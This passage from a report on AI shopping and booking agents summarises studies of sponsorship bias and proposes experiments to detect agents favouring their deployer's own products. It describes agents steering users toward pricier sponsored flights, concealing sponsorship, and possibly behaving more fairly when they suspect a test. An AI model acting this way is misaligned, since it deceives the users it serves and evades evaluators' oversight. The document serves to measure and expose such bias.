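| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

A model that rarely recommends the sponsored flight may still interrupt a booking to mention it. An interruption does less harm than a bad purchase, and some users would welcome news of an alternative, though probably not one that costs much more. The assistants rarely hid the price but hid the sponsorship much more often, and the researchers found no false statements about either flight. They didn't measure which flight the assistant finally booked, so even the purchase experiment measures what models write at the point of sale.

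Some published figures conflict. The abstract gives GPT-5.1's interruption rate as 94 per cent, which is its rate with reasoning for poorer users, while the introduction gives the overall average of 88 per cent. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the text reports 28 and 50 per cent for the two types of user, but the detailed results, which the table above uses, range from 56 to 90 per cent. Press reports contain other errors. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reported that all but eight models favoured the sponsored flight in most cases, but the correct number is five. The mistake may have arisen because eight models stayed above 50 per cent with poorer users.

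### What asking for a table achieved

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments in May 2026 with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The prompt that nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations asked the model to make a comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The researchers also tested the cheapest-flight instruction almost on its own, and they tested two other additions to the user's message.

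| Addition to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

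Most of the improvement came without a table, so a clear rule for choosing probably matters more than the table format. Asking the agent to disregard sponsorship is more relevant to matched options, where neither is cheaper, but it works only if the user suspects a bias and knows what to forbid.

Such measurements can also depend heavily on the classifier. In the follow-up, three language models classified the same 1,000 replies and counted 47, 65 and 71 per cent of them as sponsored recommendations. A booking test that reads the purchase from the action log avoids this problem.

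The interruption results replicated unevenly. GPT-4o mentioned the sponsored flight in 79 per cent of trials, close to the 82 per cent average in the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 11 per cent, compared with about 81 per cent originally.

### The missing test

The most important case for self-preferencing in shops is an agent choosing between its deployer's own product and a matched rival product, with no instruction to favour either. None of these experiments covers that case, and no published study seems to have tested it.

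In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, Wadi and Ma experimentally varied whom a shopping agent acted for. According to the paper's subtitle, assigning the agent a role induces sponsorship bias. The paper is relevant to whether an agent sides with the company that runs it, but it concerns sponsored products rather than a company's own.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested a mild incentive at an earlier stage of a purchase. GPT-6 Sol wrote one question for a simulated shopper choosing between two products. In a separate session, the same model recommended a product based on the shopper's answer, without being told which one was sponsored. Telling the question-writer that the platform benefited from one product, while instructing it to remain helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's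 raised the sponsored product's share from 40 to 70 per cent.

The null result suggests that a model may not change its behaviour much just because its deployer would profit. But the 40 cases came from only 20 distinct situations, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The incentive also applied only to the question, not to the final recommendation.

The flight experiments offer some support for the same idea. In *Just Ask for a Table*, raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by 5 points or less, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model responded to the deployer's request but hardly at all to how much money the deployer would make. If current models behave the same way, ownership without an instruction might have little effect.

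The identity experiments by Lehr and colleagues suggest otherwise. The models they tested favoured an invented company merely because the prompt named it as their developer. It is not known whether a model would also favour a company named as its deployer, or whether word associations would carry over to purchases.

Amazon trains the Nova models and sells Amazon Basics goods, so testing whether its models favour its own products would take little extra work. In ACES, none of the three models ever chose the Amazon Basics stapler when the researchers changed only the products' positions. A tester could give the same pages to a Nova model and use those three as controls. If Nova regularly bought the stapler, the difference would be easy to see. Nova might still choose it because it is more familiar with Amazon's products. Swapping the brand names between otherwise identical staplers would help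 to separate that effect from the influence of the stapler's other features.

### A test for a shop

ACES needs only a few changes to measure whether an agent favours its deployer's brands. The tester would replace the brands with invented ones, because a prompt claiming that the shop owns a famous brand could contradict what the model has learned. The agent would work for the shop. In some scenarios, its system prompt would include a sentence such as "Calder is one of our own brands", with the brand chosen at random from those on the page. In others, the sentence would be "We have stocked Calder since 2019", because merely mentioning a brand could draw the agent's attention to it. In the rest, the prompt would mention no brand. None of the prompts would ask the agent to favour a brand.

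The logit model then needs two more terms:

Vᵢⱼ = (the ACES terms) + β_own·ownᵢⱼ + β_mention·mentionᵢⱼ.

Here "own" marks the brand described in the prompt as the shop's, and "mention" marks a brand that is only named there. The effect of ownership is β_own − β_mention. The listing itself has no ownership label, so an agent's reaction to such a label can't distort the result.

To measure what a label adds, the tester would put "Our brand" on the listing in half of the ownership scenarios. An agent described as an independent assistant would see the same labelled and unlabelled pages. If the label changed both agents' choices equally, it would be working like any other badge. If it made only the shop's agent choose the product more often, it would be strengthening that agent's preference for its own company.

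Allouah and colleagues collected about 3,900 choices per model, which gave a standard error of roughly 0.07 for the "Sponsored" tag. If the tester estimated each new term as precisely, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.10, and the test would detect an effect of 0.28 about four times in five. An effect of that size would raise a product's share from 10 to 13 per cent. With a price coefficient of −1.6, it would let the shop charge about 19 per cent more for its own brand without losing sales (exp(0.28/1.6) ≈ 1.19).

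Tests need to cover several product categories because agents' preferences depend on what they are buying. Khan and colleagues found that models chose Best Buy in 97 per cent of electronics comparisons but only 51 per cent of grocery comparisons. An agent might likewise favour a supermarket's own-brand pasta but not its own-brand headphones.

### A test for a hotel site

A hotel booking takes more steps than a purchase in ACES, where the agent chooses from a single page. The sandbox should so include search results, a page for each hotel and a booking form, and the tester should record every step. The two hotels being compared would have the same price, rating, location, cancellation terms and loyalty points, and the agent would use the same form to book either.

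The tester would leave the listings unchanged and vary the company that runs the agent. In one version the system prompt says that the company owns hotel A, in another that it owns hotel B, and in a third that it owns neither. The action-level tilt is

½ × [P(books A | company owns A) − P(books A | company owns B)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent books hotel A 60 per cent of the time when its company owns A, 36 per cent when it owns B and 45 per cent when it owns neither. The tilt is half the 24-point difference between the first two figures, or 12 points. With 400 independent requests in each version, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 15 points. The agent slightly prefers hotel B when its company owns neither, but this preference cancels out because the tilt compares a version where the company owns A with one where it owns B.

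The log can show where the tilt arises. For example, an agent might open its own company's page first, or never open the rival's. A hotel's position in the results can also affect whether the agent opens its page. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. Agents searched more widely than people but were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the results. Each hotel should therefore appear equally often at the top, in the middle and at the bottom. If the agent asks the user a question before it searches, the tester should check whether the question covers both hotels' strengths or only those of its own company's hotel.

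The tester should also adapt the purchase experiment by Wu and colleagues. In half of the runs, the user asks for a rival's hotel by name, and in the other half, for one owned by the agent's company. If the agent mentions its own company's hotel in 60 of 100 requests for the rival's, but mentions the rival's in only 20 of 100 requests for its own company's, the 40-point difference is a sign of favouritism. An agent that mentioned the alternative 60 times in both cases would just tend to mention alternatives, whichever company owned them.

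Finding no bias towards the company's own hotels means little unless the test could have detected it. To check this, the tester should repeat some bookings with a mild request to prioritise those hotels. If the request changes the agent's choice but simply stating who owns the hotels doesn't, the agent follows commercial instructions but doesn't act on ownership alone. If neither has any effect, the agent may have overlooked the sentence, or the hotels may differ in some way that determines the choice.

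### From the sandbox to the consumer product

Sandbox testers usually access a model through its API, whereas shoppers use a finished product. The shop's format seems to matter less than one might expect. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a text list of product data, agents still favoured certain positions, avoided "Sponsored" items and preferred "Overall Pick" ones.

The wrapper can matter much more, as the tests of ChatGPT's website and Claude Code showed. A shopping product can also have commercial connections that an API test lacks. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a checkout that lets people buy within ChatGPT, which could steer an agent towards the sellers that support it.

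A tester could check whether a sandbox resembles the live product by running 100 ordinary searches in the product, stopping before payment, and then giving the same listings to the sandbox agent. If the live product selected its own company's option 70 times and the sandbox agent did so 50 times, the sandbox would be missing something that affects the choice. The tester would have to repeat this comparison after each model upgrade, because an upgrade can change which listings a model favours. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the ACES page in its preview version and the top row after its official release.

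### Agents that recognise a test

Two hotels are rarely equal in every respect, so a capable model may suspect that someone invented a matched pair. In the Free Systems experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the benchmark figures in its prompt seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI. If an agent behaves more even-handedly when it suspects a test, the results will understate its usual favouritism.

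The shop test reduces this risk because its products differ in price, rating and reviews. For hotels, the tester could make the two rooms equally appealing overall instead of identical. One might be €4 cheaper and the other rated 0.1 stars higher. The tester would adjust the difference until an agent whose company owns neither hotel books each about half the time. Because this match depends on that agent's judgement, the tester should also use identical pairs.

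The tester can tell the agent in a random half of the runs that the site is a test environment. This would be more informative than searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, which would catch only the suspicions it writes down. If the agent's preference for its own company's products shrinks in the runs where it is told, its behaviour depends on whether it thinks the purchase is real, and the tester should give more weight to results from the live product.
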